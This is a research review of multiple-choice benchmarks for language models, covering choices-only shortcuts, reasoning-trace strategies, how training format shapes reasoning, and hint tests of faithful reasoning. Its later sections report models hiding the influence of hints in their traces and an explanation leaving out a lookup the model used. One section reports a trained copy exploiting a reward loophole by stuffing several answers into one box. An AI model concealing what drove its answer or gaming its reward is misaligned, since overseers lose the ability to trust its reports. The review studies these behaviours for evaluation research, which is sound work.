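The entropy question shows that a model can also fail to use an obvious clue. It asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas slowly doubles its volume at constant temperature. The gas gains about 2.88 J/K and its surroundings lose the same amount, so the total is zero. Gemma3-27B calculated only the gas's change. Given the options, it chose 3.2 J/K as the closest to its result, even though the correct answer was the only one without a unit.

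Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested more systematically whether models ignore the question. They built 820 questions in pairs from six commonsense benchmarks. Both questions in a pair had the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but different correct answers, so a model that looked only at the options would get half of them right. If some models owed their high rank on the original benchmarks to clues in the options, they should have ranked lower on this set. None of the 12 models dropped much in rank, and the correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's tau) was about 0.9.

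This is good evidence that clues in the options didn't determine those rankings, but they could still have raised the scores. The models also date from 2024 or earlier and answered without reasoning first.

### Reasoning models without the question

A model that can reason at length might find more clues in the options. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2026) tested this with 12 models from six families, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. They drew 1,000 random questions from each of ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. Each model answered with and without seeing the question, and with and without reasoning first. The researchers turned reasoning on or off with a built-in setting where a model had one, and by changing the prompt for others, such as Command R and DeepSeek-V3.

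Testing twelve models on three benchmarks gives 36 settings. When the models could see the question, reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 settings (the paper's introduction gives 27). When they saw only the options, it improved accuracy in 15. The highest options-only score the researchers highlight is GPT-5's 55.7% on ARC, where chance is about 25%.

The gains from reasoning without the question were uneven. On ARC, GPT-5 Mini rose from 46.4% to 52.9%, while Command R fell from 45.3% to 44.4%. Letting GPT-5 Mini reason more made its traces much longer but barely raised its choices-only score. A model therefore seems able to get most of the information it can from the options without a long trace.

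Without reasoning, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored almost as well on SuperGPQA, the hardest of the three benchmarks, when they couldn't see the question as when they could. Their scores with the question could therefore have come largely from clues in the options. Reasoning widened the gap, which suggests that these models needed to reason to make good use of the question.

The prompt told models to use "any strategy necessary", so the instruction may explain some of this behaviour. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger also tried a standard prompt from a public testing library. Scores mostly fell a little when models reasoned, largely because some models declined to answer, but scores stayed well above chance. Adding "I don't know" as a fifth option had a similarly small effect.

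### The strategies in the traces

To find out how models choose without the question, one researcher read 180 traces on ARC questions, 60 each from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Qwen3 model. The traces included both right and wrong answers. The researcher sorted the models' methods into five strategies, several of which can appear in the same trace. A second researcher independently labelled 20 of the traces, and the two agreed 93% of the time.

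| Strategy | Example from a trace |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts | The model favours "need energy to survive" because it is true of living things in general |
| Elimination | It rejects a food chain because spiders don't eat grass and rabbits don't eat mice |
| Noticing patterns | It points out that three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Inferring the question | It decides that the question must be about how to get reliable results |
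| Shallow cues | It picks 1.5 because this is the "messiest" number |

People use similar methods in exams. Zotos and colleagues mention test-takers who quickly rule out absurd options or choose a broad option because it covers all the others they know to be correct. Elimination and recall require some knowledge of the subject, unlike picking the messiest number.

In the trace for the options oil, coal, trees and aluminum, the model combined several strategies. It looked for the odd one out and found two candidates, since trees were the only renewable resource and aluminum was the only metal. It chose trees because a question about renewable resources seemed more common in schools.

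Models often tried to infer the question, but doing so did not significantly predict success on either ARC or MMLU. However, when models guessed at the question on ARC, the guess matched the original's meaning in 83% of cases where they picked the correct option, compared with 9% where they picked a wrong one. The figures for MMLU were 77% and 13%. No guess matched the original word for word, which makes simple memorisation less likely, although Balepur, Desai and Rudinger don't rule out leaked questions.

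The 83% shows that good guesses about the question go with correct answers, but not which came first. Models may recover the question and then answer it. Alternatively, a model might first settle on trees because they look like the odd one out, and then think of a question to which trees would be the answer. That question would often match the original, because the correct answer narrows down what the question could be.

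Relying on shallow cues was the only strategy that significantly predicted failure on ARC. The paper's text also lists traces that don't support their own answer as a predictor of failure, but that result falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. On MMLU, no strategy predicted success or failure.

### The car engine

One ARC item shows how a shallow cue works and how a test designer can remove it. Test-takers must choose which of four things would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that releases heat): a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. The answer is the car engine, because it burns fuel.

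Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine without seeing the question. The reason given in its trace was that the other three options belong in a kitchen. This reasoning involves no chemistry, and it would have led to the same choice even if the question had been about which item contains food.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger then replaced the car engine with a gas stove. A stove also burns fuel, so a student who understands exothermic reactions can still answer the question. But all four options can now be found in a kitchen. Without the question, the model answered incorrectly. It chose a different outlier, the glass bottle, because the other three options have to do with heating or preserving food.

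The change follows a standard rule for writing exam questions, that the options should be similar in kind. It also makes the glass bottle the new odd one out. This is harmless in a single question, but if a designer rewrote a whole test so that the odd one out was always wrong, test-takers could learn to avoid it.

### Removing questions that give themselves away

Another fix is to delete every question that a model can answer from the options alone. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tried this on 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options of each question, eight times in random order, and removed the questions it got right at least five times. This left 8,128 questions, on which Haiku scored 20.4% from the options alone, below the 25% expected from guessing.

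Stronger models could still guess many of the remaining answers without seeing the questions. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%. Most of the 18 models that took no part in the filtering stayed close to chance after Ovcharov corrected for their bias towards certain answer positions. The correction matters because Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% by answering A 92% of the time, and A was correct slightly more often than the other letters.

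The strongest models seem to have picked the options that sounded like real law. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and the correct answer is to perform "minor everyday transactions". A distractor replaces "minor" with "various", which isn't the wording of the legal code. Someone who knows the code could spot the difference without reading the question. Simple rules don't explain the models' scores, since always picking the option with the most words would score only 30.1% on the full exam. Ovcharov also found no evidence that the models scored well because they had memorised the published questions.

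Rewriting the distractors worked no better. It lowered the choices-only score to 16.8%, well below chance, which means the options still contained a pattern. A test-taker who knew that the most plausible option was usually wrong could score above chance by avoiding it.

The form of the options mattered more than the subject. Ovcharov found no such problem in LEXam, another collection of law questions. LEXam has options such as "i and iii" that refer to statements in the question, so a model given only these options has no legal content to recognise.

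### Is it a defect or a skill?

Researchers disagree about what it means when models answer correctly from the choices alone. Chandak and colleagues see it as a built-in weakness of multiple choice and would remove the options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger argue that it is only sometimes a flaw, because models often succeed by using skills the test was meant to measure, or harder ones such as inferring the missing question.

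The classifier results strongly support the first view in one respect, because they show that right and wrong options differ in ways a model can learn without seeing the question. But Qwen3-4B also knows many facts from its original training, so it could have rejected some options because they were false. Chandak and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeBERTa, an older model with about 500 million parameters, which presumably knows much less. DeBERTa did about as well as Qwen3-4B on MMLU, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA v2, so much of the classifier's success on these benchmarks probably came from surface patterns.

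The traces support the second view, since they contain more recall, elimination and attempts to guess the question than shallow cues. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger also read traces in which the models were given the question. They found shallow cues there too, but usually after the model had solved the problem. In a question about a turtle's speed, for example, one model wrote that some of the listed speeds were too fast for a turtle. The comment served as a check on the answer, and the model would probably have answered correctly without it.

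An ordinary benchmark score is too high if the options earn a model marks that it couldn't have earned otherwise. A model that infers the question about renewable resources from the options and answers it would almost certainly be right with the question in front of it, so its choices-only success doesn't mean that its ordinary score is too high. But a model that doesn't know what "exothermic" means and picks the car engine because of the kitchen items gains a mark it shouldn't have. Both successes count equally in a choices-only score, so that score alone isn't enough to explain why scores rise when models see the options.

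In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) tried to separate items with shortcuts from items where models infer the question from the options. They had three strong models answer from the options alone and guess the question. They counted an item as having a shortcut only if the models chose the right answer but guessed a different question. This condition cut the share of suspect items on TruthfulQA from 83% to 6%. Removing the suspect items from 12 benchmarks left the ranking of ten models unchanged.

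The 6% figure is probably too low. The options in TruthfulQA often reveal the topic, so a model can guess the question correctly and still use a shallow cue to choose its answer. Chandak and colleagues cite work by Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja, who reached high accuracy on the original TruthfulQA by looking for the odd one out. If an item has both an easily guessed question and an answer that stands out, the *BenchMarker* method would not count it as a shortcut.

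The argument that models use real skills also depends on their traces being accurate. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger ran three checks. Models usually gave the same answer with and without reasoning, and GPT-5 could tell from a trace which option the model had chosen more than 90% of the time. For the third, they altered the options in 42 questions, for example by duplicating the correct answer or adding "banana" to a list of scientific aims. The models always mentioned the change or switched their answer.

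These checks rule out traces that have nothing to do with the answer, but not a model that picks an option by a surface pattern and then writes a plausible reason for it. Such a model would give the same answer without reasoning, and its trace would point clearly to that answer. It might also mention an option as strange as "banana" without mentioning its own slight preference for longer options. The researchers treat the traces only as soft evidence.

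Even in simple arithmetic, a model's explanation can leave out part of how it reached the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and 60. When asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one but didn't mention the lookup.

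Changing the options, as in the car engine item, tests whether a model uses a strategy without relying on the model's own explanation. If a model picks the odd one out, its choice should change when a different option becomes the odd one out. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger present this as a case study of one question. Repeating the test on hundreds of questions, with the question visible as well as hidden, would give a much better estimate of how many correct answers come from shallow cues.

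## Does the answer format change how a model reasons?

To find out whether a model reasons differently without answer options, researchers have to compare its reasoning traces with and without them. The traces in the previous section came from multiple-choice questions, so they provide only half of that comparison. Comparing scores isn't enough, because a model can reach the same answer in several ways. To compare thousands of long traces, researchers need a way to turn text into numbers.

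Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The CoT Encyclopedia*, developed such a method and used it to compare models trained on questions with and without answer options. They concluded that the format of the training questions affects reasoning far more than the subject does, and repeated this in the summary of their 2026 conference version. Their evidence that format affects reasoning is fairly good, but they have much weaker evidence that the subject has little effect.

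### How the CoT Encyclopedia labels traces

Earlier researchers usually decided in advance what to look for in a trace, such as backtracking (returning to an earlier step). Lee and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, propose the categories instead. They used traces from three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Redux (a corrected subset of MMLU) and MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH). Their method has five steps:

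1. GPT-4o reads a trace and lists ways to describe its reasoning, each as a pair of opposites such as "top-down" and "bottom-up". This produced 4,057 pairs.
2. An embedding model converts each pair into a list of numbers, so that pairs with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A clustering program groups similar pairs. Six groups gave the clearest separation, and the most central pair in each group represents it.
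4. GPT-4o writes a rubric for each of the six pairs, with definitions and examples.
5. GPT-4o reads each trace again and chooses one label from each pair.

| Dimension | One label | The opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical perspective | Top-down: starts from the overall structure | Bottom-up: starts from the details |
| Scope of approach | Focused: considers few possibilities | Broad: explores many before narrowing down |
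| Reasoning type | Inductive: generalises from examples | Deductive: applies general rules |
| Idea development | Sequential: follows one idea at a time | Parallel: develops several together |
| Verification focus | Data-driven: follows the evidence | Hypothesis-driven: tests a specific guess |
| Clarification approach | Iterative: clarifies the problem gradually | Immediate: clarifies it at the start |

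Each trace gets only one of the two labels, even if it starts broad and then narrows. To check the method, four people judged 25 traces each. They found its results reasonable in 92% to 97% of cases, compared with 51% for an analysis based on four predefined behaviours. But they were judging GPT-4o's output, which is easier than labelling a trace from scratch. Each trace also had only one judge, so the check doesn't measure how often people would agree.

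### Measuring the size of a difference

Lee and colleagues report the differences between models as Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size. Cohen's d is normally the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual values vary. If one model's traces average 600 words, another's average 500, and the standard deviation is 200 words, d is 100/200 = 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

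A label such as "bottom-up" has no average length, only a share of traces that receive it. The values in the study match a version of the measure for percentages, usually called Cohen's h:

h = 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and the angles are in radians. If 50% of one model's traces are bottom-up, the effect is about 0.2 when the other model's share is 60%, 0.5 when it is 74%, and 0.8 when it is 86%.

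### Training with and without options

For the main experiment, Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train copies of a 7-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1. One copy was trained on free-form problems from NuminaMath, a mathematics collection. Another was trained on the same problems in multiple-choice form, with the correct answer listed among four distractors that GPT-4o had written. Each training set had 100,000 examples.

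The model made three attempts at each problem, and the training reinforced the correct ones only if at least one other attempt was wrong.

This kind of training can reward guessing when questions come with answer options. A blind guess among five options is right 20% of the time, so three blind guesses have a 48% chance of including both right and wrong answers. The training then reinforces whatever the model wrote before the lucky guess. Without options, three blind guesses will almost certainly all be wrong, so there is nothing to reinforce. Options also allow the model to earn a reward by elimination.

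The two copies reasoned very differently on MATH-500, which has no options:

| Label | Trained with options | Trained without options | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 84.1% | 13.1% | 1.58 |
| Deductive | 81.9% | 14.1% | 1.49 |
| Broad | 85.9% | 32.9% | 1.15 |
| Parallel | about 2% | 34.8% | 0.99 |
| Hypothesis-driven | 13.7% | 52.2% | 0.86 |
| Immediate | 11.4% | 38.5% | 0.65 |

(The study prints the 2% as 0.02, but its effect size fits a share of about 2%.) These are large effects. The largest difference among the three 32-billion-parameter models, which different teams trained, was 0.46 on the same benchmarks.

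The effects were smaller on the two multiple-choice benchmarks, averaging 0.25 across the six dimensions on GPQA-Diamond and 0.43 on MMLU-Redux, compared with 1.12 on MATH-500. Perhaps the copy trained with options reasoned unusually on MATH-500 because that benchmark has none. But MATH-500 also differs from the other two in subject, so this is only a guess.

Training with options didn't produce a consistent reasoning style either. The copy trained with options reasoned bottom-up more often than the other copy on GPQA-Diamond (63.9% against 46.3%) but less often on MMLU-Redux (39.5% against 59.2%).

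### "Wait" and the search for an answer

Lee and colleagues also tested both copies on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended requests. The copy trained without options used the word "wait" 8.76 times per answer, compared with 1.89 for the other copy. Reasoning models often write "wait" when they go back to check a step. The copy trained without options also wrote longer answers, so some of the difference must come from length.

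Lee and colleagues concluded from the Arena-Hard answers that the copy trained with options compares several approaches early on, like a breadth-first search, while the other follows one approach and checks it repeatedly, like a depth-first search. In a problem about dividing toys fairly between two children, for example, the copy trained with options abandoned its approach twice to look for another, and the other copy kept one approach and questioned its details.

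The benchmark labels only partly support the breadth-first description. The copy trained with options was labeled "broad" much more often on MATH-500, as one would expect from a breadth-first search. But the copy trained without options was labeled "parallel" more often on all three benchmarks, which counts against it. The description therefore depends mainly on a few Arena-Hard examples.

One of those examples also shows that a description of style reveals little about the quality of the reasoning. A user asked about an error message containing "kex", short for "key exchange", from sshd, a program that accepts secure remote logins. The copy trained with options mistook KEX for a blockchain protocol and gave tidy advice based on that mistake. The other copy discussed code that the user hadn't provided. The study's analysis still describes the first answer as structured, relevant and helpful.

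### Merging the two models

Lee and colleagues then merged the two copies by averaging their parameters in different proportions. As the mix shifted from the copy trained with options towards the other, the share of bottom-up traces on MATH-500 fell steadily from nearly 85% to about 15%. The share changed less on GPQA-Diamond.

A developer could use this to get a style between the two without more training. The steady change also makes it less likely that the MATH-500 difference is just noise in GPT-4o's labels, since random labelling errors wouldn't follow the mixing ratio. But it can't show whether a second pair of training runs would have given the same results.

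### Does format matter more than subject?

To measure the effect of subject, Lee and colleagues compared training on multiple-choice mathematics with training on multiple-choice science and common-sense questions. The largest effect was 0.08 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.14 on MMLU-Redux. However, they trained models on only three of the four possible combinations of subject and format:

| Training questions | Without options | With options |
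|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | Yes |
| Science and common sense | No | Yes |

They left out the fourth because free-form science answers are hard for a program to check. They therefore compared subjects only when the model had options, which may hide the effect of subject. A model that goes through options one at a time could write similar traces about chemistry and algebra. Without options, it might recall facts for the chemistry question and calculate for the algebra question. The experiment can't rule this out, so it doesn't show that subject has little effect on free-form work.

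Lee and colleagues also report inconsistent numbers. They write that the effects of subject were consistently below 0.2, but their detailed results for MATH-500 include values of 0.37 and 0.44. All six MATH-500 values match those from a comparison of two 32-billion-parameter models, so they were probably copied by mistake. The percentages beside them imply effects below 0.1, but those for the mathematics-trained copy are identical to its percentages on MMLU-Redux, so at least one set of percentages is probably wrong.

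The copy trained on multiple-choice mathematics has different results in the format and subject comparisons, though they should be the same. On GPQA-Diamond, its share of "immediate" traces is 21.0% in one and 40.4% in the other. This difference is an effect size of about 0.43, nearly twice the 0.22 that the study reports for format on the same label. If the figures come from separate training runs, chance differences between runs can be larger than some of the format effects. The largest effects on MATH-500 are harder to attribute to such differences.

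The study's example of a multiple-choice training question is about the hardness of diamond, which raises another doubt. If the copy of the model trained on multiple-choice questions also practised on science questions, the comparison varied the subject as well as the format.

*Discover the distinguishing and effective reasoning patterns among LLMs via an LLM* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that subject and model size have little effect. Its method also has a language model propose differences between traces, but tests them by using them to predict which model wrote an unseen trace. Across 12 open-source reasoning models, it distinguished models that differed in size, family or target domain with 80% to 100% accuracy. Models built for different domains usually differ in other ways too, so this doesn't isolate the effect of subject. But it suggests that six broad labels can miss differences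 that a more flexible method would find.

### Other limits of the training experiment

Training cut off each attempt at 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), while the tests allowed 32,768. An attempt cut off before giving an answer received no reward, so training favored short attempts for both copies. Answer options make short attempts easier, because a model can pick a letter without finishing the calculation. The limit may therefore have made the copy trained with options more concise than it would otherwise have been.

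The distractors are another possible cause. The choices-only tests showed that models can learn to tell machine-written distractors from correct answers without solving the problem. A model trained on GPT-4o's distractors may have partly learned to do this, and distractors written by teachers might have led to a different style.

Lee and colleagues ran the experiment at only one model size. They found that the 1.5-, 7- and 32-billion-parameter distillations of DeepSeek-R1 had similar labels, with most differences below 0.1, but we would expect some similarity because all three learned from the same model's traces. This similarity doesn't show that training with options would change a larger model by the same amount.

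The experiment varied the format of the training questions, not the test questions, so it can't show how one model's trace changes when a tester removes the options from a question. The "free-form" copy also trained only on problems with short, checkable answers. The comparison therefore covers the effect of options, but not the effect of training on essays or other tasks without an answer key.

### Giving up a correct answer

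Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) studied test format in *Thinking Past the Answer*. They wanted to know how often a model reaches the correct answer and then reasons its way to a wrong one, which they call harmful overthinking. If the model keeps reasoning after reaching the correct answer and its final answer is still correct, they call it verbose overthinking.

They tested five reasoning models that accept images and text, on six benchmarks of diagrams, visual mathematics and general questions about images. They split each trace into steps at the line breaks and used forced answering before the first step and after every step. This meant adding a first-person sentence about suddenly having found the answer, followed by the start of an answer box. A second language model then extracted the answer. They counted a trace as harmful overthinking if any early answer was correct but the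 final one was wrong.

In one example, a model had to work out what would happen to a food web if the gulls disappeared. It first answered correctly that krill would decrease. After more reasoning, it changed its answer to herring, although herring would increase according to its own explanation.

The rate of harmful overthinking was 11% for multiple-choice questions and 24% for free-form ones, apparently as shares of the questions that a model answered correctly at some point in its trace. Caldarella and colleagues suggest that a fixed list of options keeps the model from drifting, because it only has to check the listed answers. Without a list, it can change its answer to anything.

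The higher free-form rate is surprising because guessing should make the multiple-choice rate higher. A model that guessed blindly among four options at five points in its trace, the last being its final answer, would count as having given up a correct answer on 51% of questions without knowing any of the answers. Lucky guesses are much rarer on free-form questions, so Caldarella and colleagues reasonably conclude that random changes of answer can't explain the gap.

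Differences between the questions could explain the gap, though, because the two rates come from different mixes of benchmarks, not from the same questions with and without options. One model, R1-VL, gave up a correct answer on 7.8% of questions in AI2D, a set of science diagrams, but on 23.3% in MathVision, a harder set of visual math problems. If the free-form questions were harder or needed longer traces, the models had more opportunities to go wrong.

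The text-only results have the same problem. Qwen3 gave up a correct answer on 33.3% of AIME 2025 questions, which are free-form, and on 22.1% of GPQA questions, which are multiple-choice. But its AIME traces were about three times as long, averaging 373 steps against 126 for GPQA. AIME 2025 also has only 30 different questions, so its rate is imprecise.

In one test, the researchers stopped each model once its answer had stayed the same for five steps in a row. This cut the average reasoning length from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but the rate of harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. Concise traces, like those of Lee and colleagues' copy trained with options, are therefore not necessarily more reliable.

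### Medical models in three answer formats

Neither of these studies shows whether a model trained in one format gives correct answers in another. *Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat et al., 2025) tested this on medical questions in three formats: multiple choice, a short free-form answer, and a list of possible answers ranked by likelihood. Doctors often make such a list before settling on a diagnosis.

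They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, and trained separate copies in each format. Some copies learned by supervised fine-tuning, imitating a stronger model's traces that had led to correct answers, and others by reinforcement learning. The table gives average scores across four medical benchmarks.

| Training | Multiple choice | Short answer | Correct answer in list | Rank score | List length |
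|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 43.2% | 40.0% | 33.1% | 2.4 |
| Imitation, multiple choice | 39.6% | 48.0% | 57.7% | 39.7% | 141.7 |
| Imitation, short answer | 37.7% | 46.6% | 51.2% | 38.9% | 13.9 |
| Imitation, list | 10.7% | 1.2% | 48.9% | 41.9% | 2.5 |
| Reinforcement, multiple choice | 39.3% | 46.3% | 40.1% | 33.0% | 2.3 |
| Reinforcement, short answer | 36.8% | 25.2% | 3.6% | 2.8% | 3.0 |
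| Reinforcement, list | 20.5% | 30.4% | 60.9% | 48.7% | 4.5 |

The "correct answer in list" column shows how often the right answer appeared anywhere in the list. The rank score gives full credit if the right answer comes first, half if second, a third if third, and so on. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, graded the short answers and lists. Exact matching would have given much lower scores. For example, the copy that imitated multiple-choice traces would have scored 11.1% on short answers instead of 48.0%. The last row shows results for one of three reward rules the researchers tried for lists.

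Training on multiple choice transferred well to short answers with both methods. With imitation, it led to a slightly higher short-answer score than training on short answers did. But the model trained to imitate multiple-choice traces wrote lists averaging 142 items, many of them repeats, so its 57.7% in the list column overstates how well it answers list questions.

Training on lists transferred poorly. The copy that imitated list traces kept writing lists when asked for a letter or a short answer, so the grading program couldn't extract an answer. Taveekitworachai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning transfers better between formats than imitation. That holds for the copies trained on lists, but for those trained on multiple choice or short answers, imitation gave equal or higher scores than reinforcement learning in all three formats.

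Some of these differences come from how the models presented their answers. The untrained model scored only 13.4% on multiple choice but 43.2% on short answers, so it knew more medicine than its multiple-choice score suggests. With a different prompt that had it reason first, its multiple-choice score rose to 31.2%. Much of the apparent gain from training may therefore come from learning to give the answer letter in the required format.

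The copy trained on short answers with reinforcement learning got worse at them, falling from 43.2% to 25.2%. Training rewarded any reply that contained the correct answer, so the copy learned to put several answers in the same box, which the grader in the final test rejected. Because this loophole caused the drop, the result doesn't show that free-form training harms medical reasoning.

Training format alone also doesn't determine how well a model transfers to other formats. AlphaMed, another team's medical model, started from the same Qwen model as the study's own and was trained by reinforcement learning on the same multiple-choice questions. It scored 40.5% on multiple choice, about the same as the study's model, but only 9.5% on short answers, where the study's model scored 46.3%.

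The formats don't contain exactly the same questions either. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the multiple-choice questions as free-form ones and dropped those it classified as unsuitable, which cut one benchmark from 6,150 questions to 2,180. Comparing different copies in the same column is therefore safer than comparing one copy's scores across columns.

### Comparing the three studies

Lee and colleagues and Taveekitworachai and colleagues both found that the training format still affects a model when the test uses a different format. Lee and colleagues labelled the style of traces, whereas Taveekitworachai and colleagues graded final answers and didn't analyse the traces in detail. A large change in style may have little effect on accuracy. In the medical study, the copies that imitated multiple-choice and short-answer traces scored within about 2 points of each other on both formats, though nobody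 checked whether their traces differed.

None of the three teams tested whether the many "waits" in Lee and colleagues' free-form copy are related to the higher rate of abandoned answers in Caldarella and colleagues' free-form tests. The two could be related, because a model that keeps checking its work has more chances to replace a correct answer. But the "waits" came from a model trained without options, while the abandoned answers came from models tested without them. Checking can also correct mistakes, and a count of "waits" doesn't separate useful checks from harmful ones. Testing the connection would require giving the same model the same questions with and without options, then comparing how often it checks its answer and what happens when it does.

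## Do hint tests of honest reasoning hold outside multiple choice?

Researchers have found that language models often follow a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning traces, whether or not the question lists answer options. But most published rates come from multiple-choice questions, and these rates vary so much with the hint and the grader that no single figure describes a model's honesty.

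### How the test works

Nobody can observe everything that leads a model to its answer, so researchers add one influence that they know about. With the counting problem and its options 33, 47, 53 and 59, a hint test has four steps:

1. The model answers the plain question and picks 47.
2. The researchers ask again, but add that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is 53.
3. The model switches to 53.
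4. A grader, usually another language model, reads the new trace and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

In one trace, the model might write that the professor must have a reason for choosing 53. In another, it might add 33 and 20 without subtracting the overlap and never mention the professor. A reader would take that for an ordinary mistake, even though the model made it only when given the hint.

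The usual measure is a share of the switches:

acknowledgement rate = switches to the hinted answer whose traces acknowledge the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

If a model switches its answer on 200 of 1,000 questions and acknowledges the hint in 90 of those 200 traces, the acknowledgment rate is 45%. The 800 questions without a switch don't count.

Turpin and colleagues used this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), on tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection. When they biased the prompts, for example by suggesting an answer, models changed their answers but didn't mention the bias in their explanations.

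Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, repeated the test with reasoning models on MMLU. When a professor's opinion changed DeepSeek-R1's answer, its trace acknowledged this 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model with the same base. Traces that repeated the opinion without saying it affected the answer didn't count. Reasoning models acknowledged some other hints much less often. When the user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", almost no trace from any model gave this as the reason for a changed answer.

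Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added six types of hint to questions from MMLU and GPQA in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that, across the two benchmarks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

### Where multiple choice enters the measurement

Answer options make it easy to spot when a model switches its answer, and they supply a wrong answer to use in the hint. One of Young's hints only moves the suggested answer to position A, which is impossible without options.

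Multiple-choice options also let researchers correct for answers that change by chance. Chua and Evans found that models changed 1% to 5% of their answers because of randomness or small changes in the prompt, while the hints they studied caused switches on roughly 10% to 30% of questions. A faithful trace need not mention a hint that had no effect, so attributing chance switches to the hint makes a model look less faithful than it is.

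Chen and colleagues corrected for switches to the hinted option that happen by chance. Their method assumes an equal chance of guessing any answer, according to METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). As an invented example of such a correction, suppose a model answering four-option questions switches from its original answer to the hinted option 200 times and to one of the two remaining options 40 times. If chance spreads switches evenly, each remaining option gets about 20, so about 20 of the switches to the hinted option are also due to chance. The hint then caused about 180 switches. If 90 traces acknowledge the hint, the correction raises the acknowledgment rate from 45% (90 of 200) to about 50% (90 of 180).

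With ten options, the same 40 switches would be spread over eight remaining options, or five each, and the corrected rate would be only 46%. The calculation depends on the number of options, which an open question doesn't have. This hardly matters for a question with a numerical answer when the hint is wrong, because a model is very unlikely to arrive at an arbitrary wrong number by chance. For an essay, researchers can't count the possible answers, so they would have to collect many essays without the hint to learn how much the model's answers vary anyway.

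The equal-chance assumption can also fail within multiple choice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions without any hint. Of the 52 questions the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If a hint had named the correct answer, those 16 changes would have looked like unacknowledged hint use. Partial knowledge can also make a model more likely to switch to some options than to others. Using only hints that point to wrong answers, as Young did, avoids most of this problem.

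Newer work still relies on answer options. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried to make models acknowledge hints more often by adjusting their internal activity as they wrote. They counted any choice of the hinted option as hint use. They justify this by noting that the hinted option made up 76% to 87% of all errors, when an even spread over three wrong options would give 33%. The adjustment reliably increased acknowledgement only in the largest of their three models, Gemma-3 12B, where it raised the rate on MMLU from 62% to 89%. It also worked on benchmarks other than the one used to develop it, but all the questions were multiple-choice.

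### Twelve models and two graders

Young's study, one of the largest so far, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, 300 from MMLU and 198 from GPQA-Diamond. Each hint named a random wrong option. The five types of hint that added text caused models to switch answers 10,276 times, about a third of the times they were shown those hints.

Young graded every switch in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether, according to the trace, the answer depended on the hint. In the second, a program searched the trace for phrases such as "the professor said" and counted any match as an acknowledgement. If there was no match, three other language models voted on the question Sonnet had judged.

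| What the hint claims | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before (consistency) | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it (sycophancy) | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's hidden data contain it (metadata) | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
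| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Based on Sonnet's grades, Young concludes that models acknowledge social pressure least often and rule-breaking most often. The other method doesn't support this, since it shows models acknowledging the professor hint most often. Young also writes that rankings remain stable under both methods, but Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of 12 by Sonnet's grades and first by the other method, and OLMo-3.1-32B falls from third to ninth.

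Much of the disagreement is probably about what counts as an acknowledgement. Suppose a trace mentions that a professor chose 53, then reaches 53 through its own faulty calculation. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet may classify the answer as independent of the professor's choice. The panel was also at a disadvantage because it read at most 4,000 characters of each trace, or roughly a thousand tokens, while OLMo-3-7B's median trace had 3,818 tokens.

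The rates also depend on the wording of the hints. With Sonnet as the grader, DeepSeek-R1's rate is 74.8%, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young says the likely reasons are more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and different grading standards. If two multiple-choice studies of the same model can differ by 36 points, a gap that large between a multiple-choice study and a free-form one wouldn't show that format was the cause.

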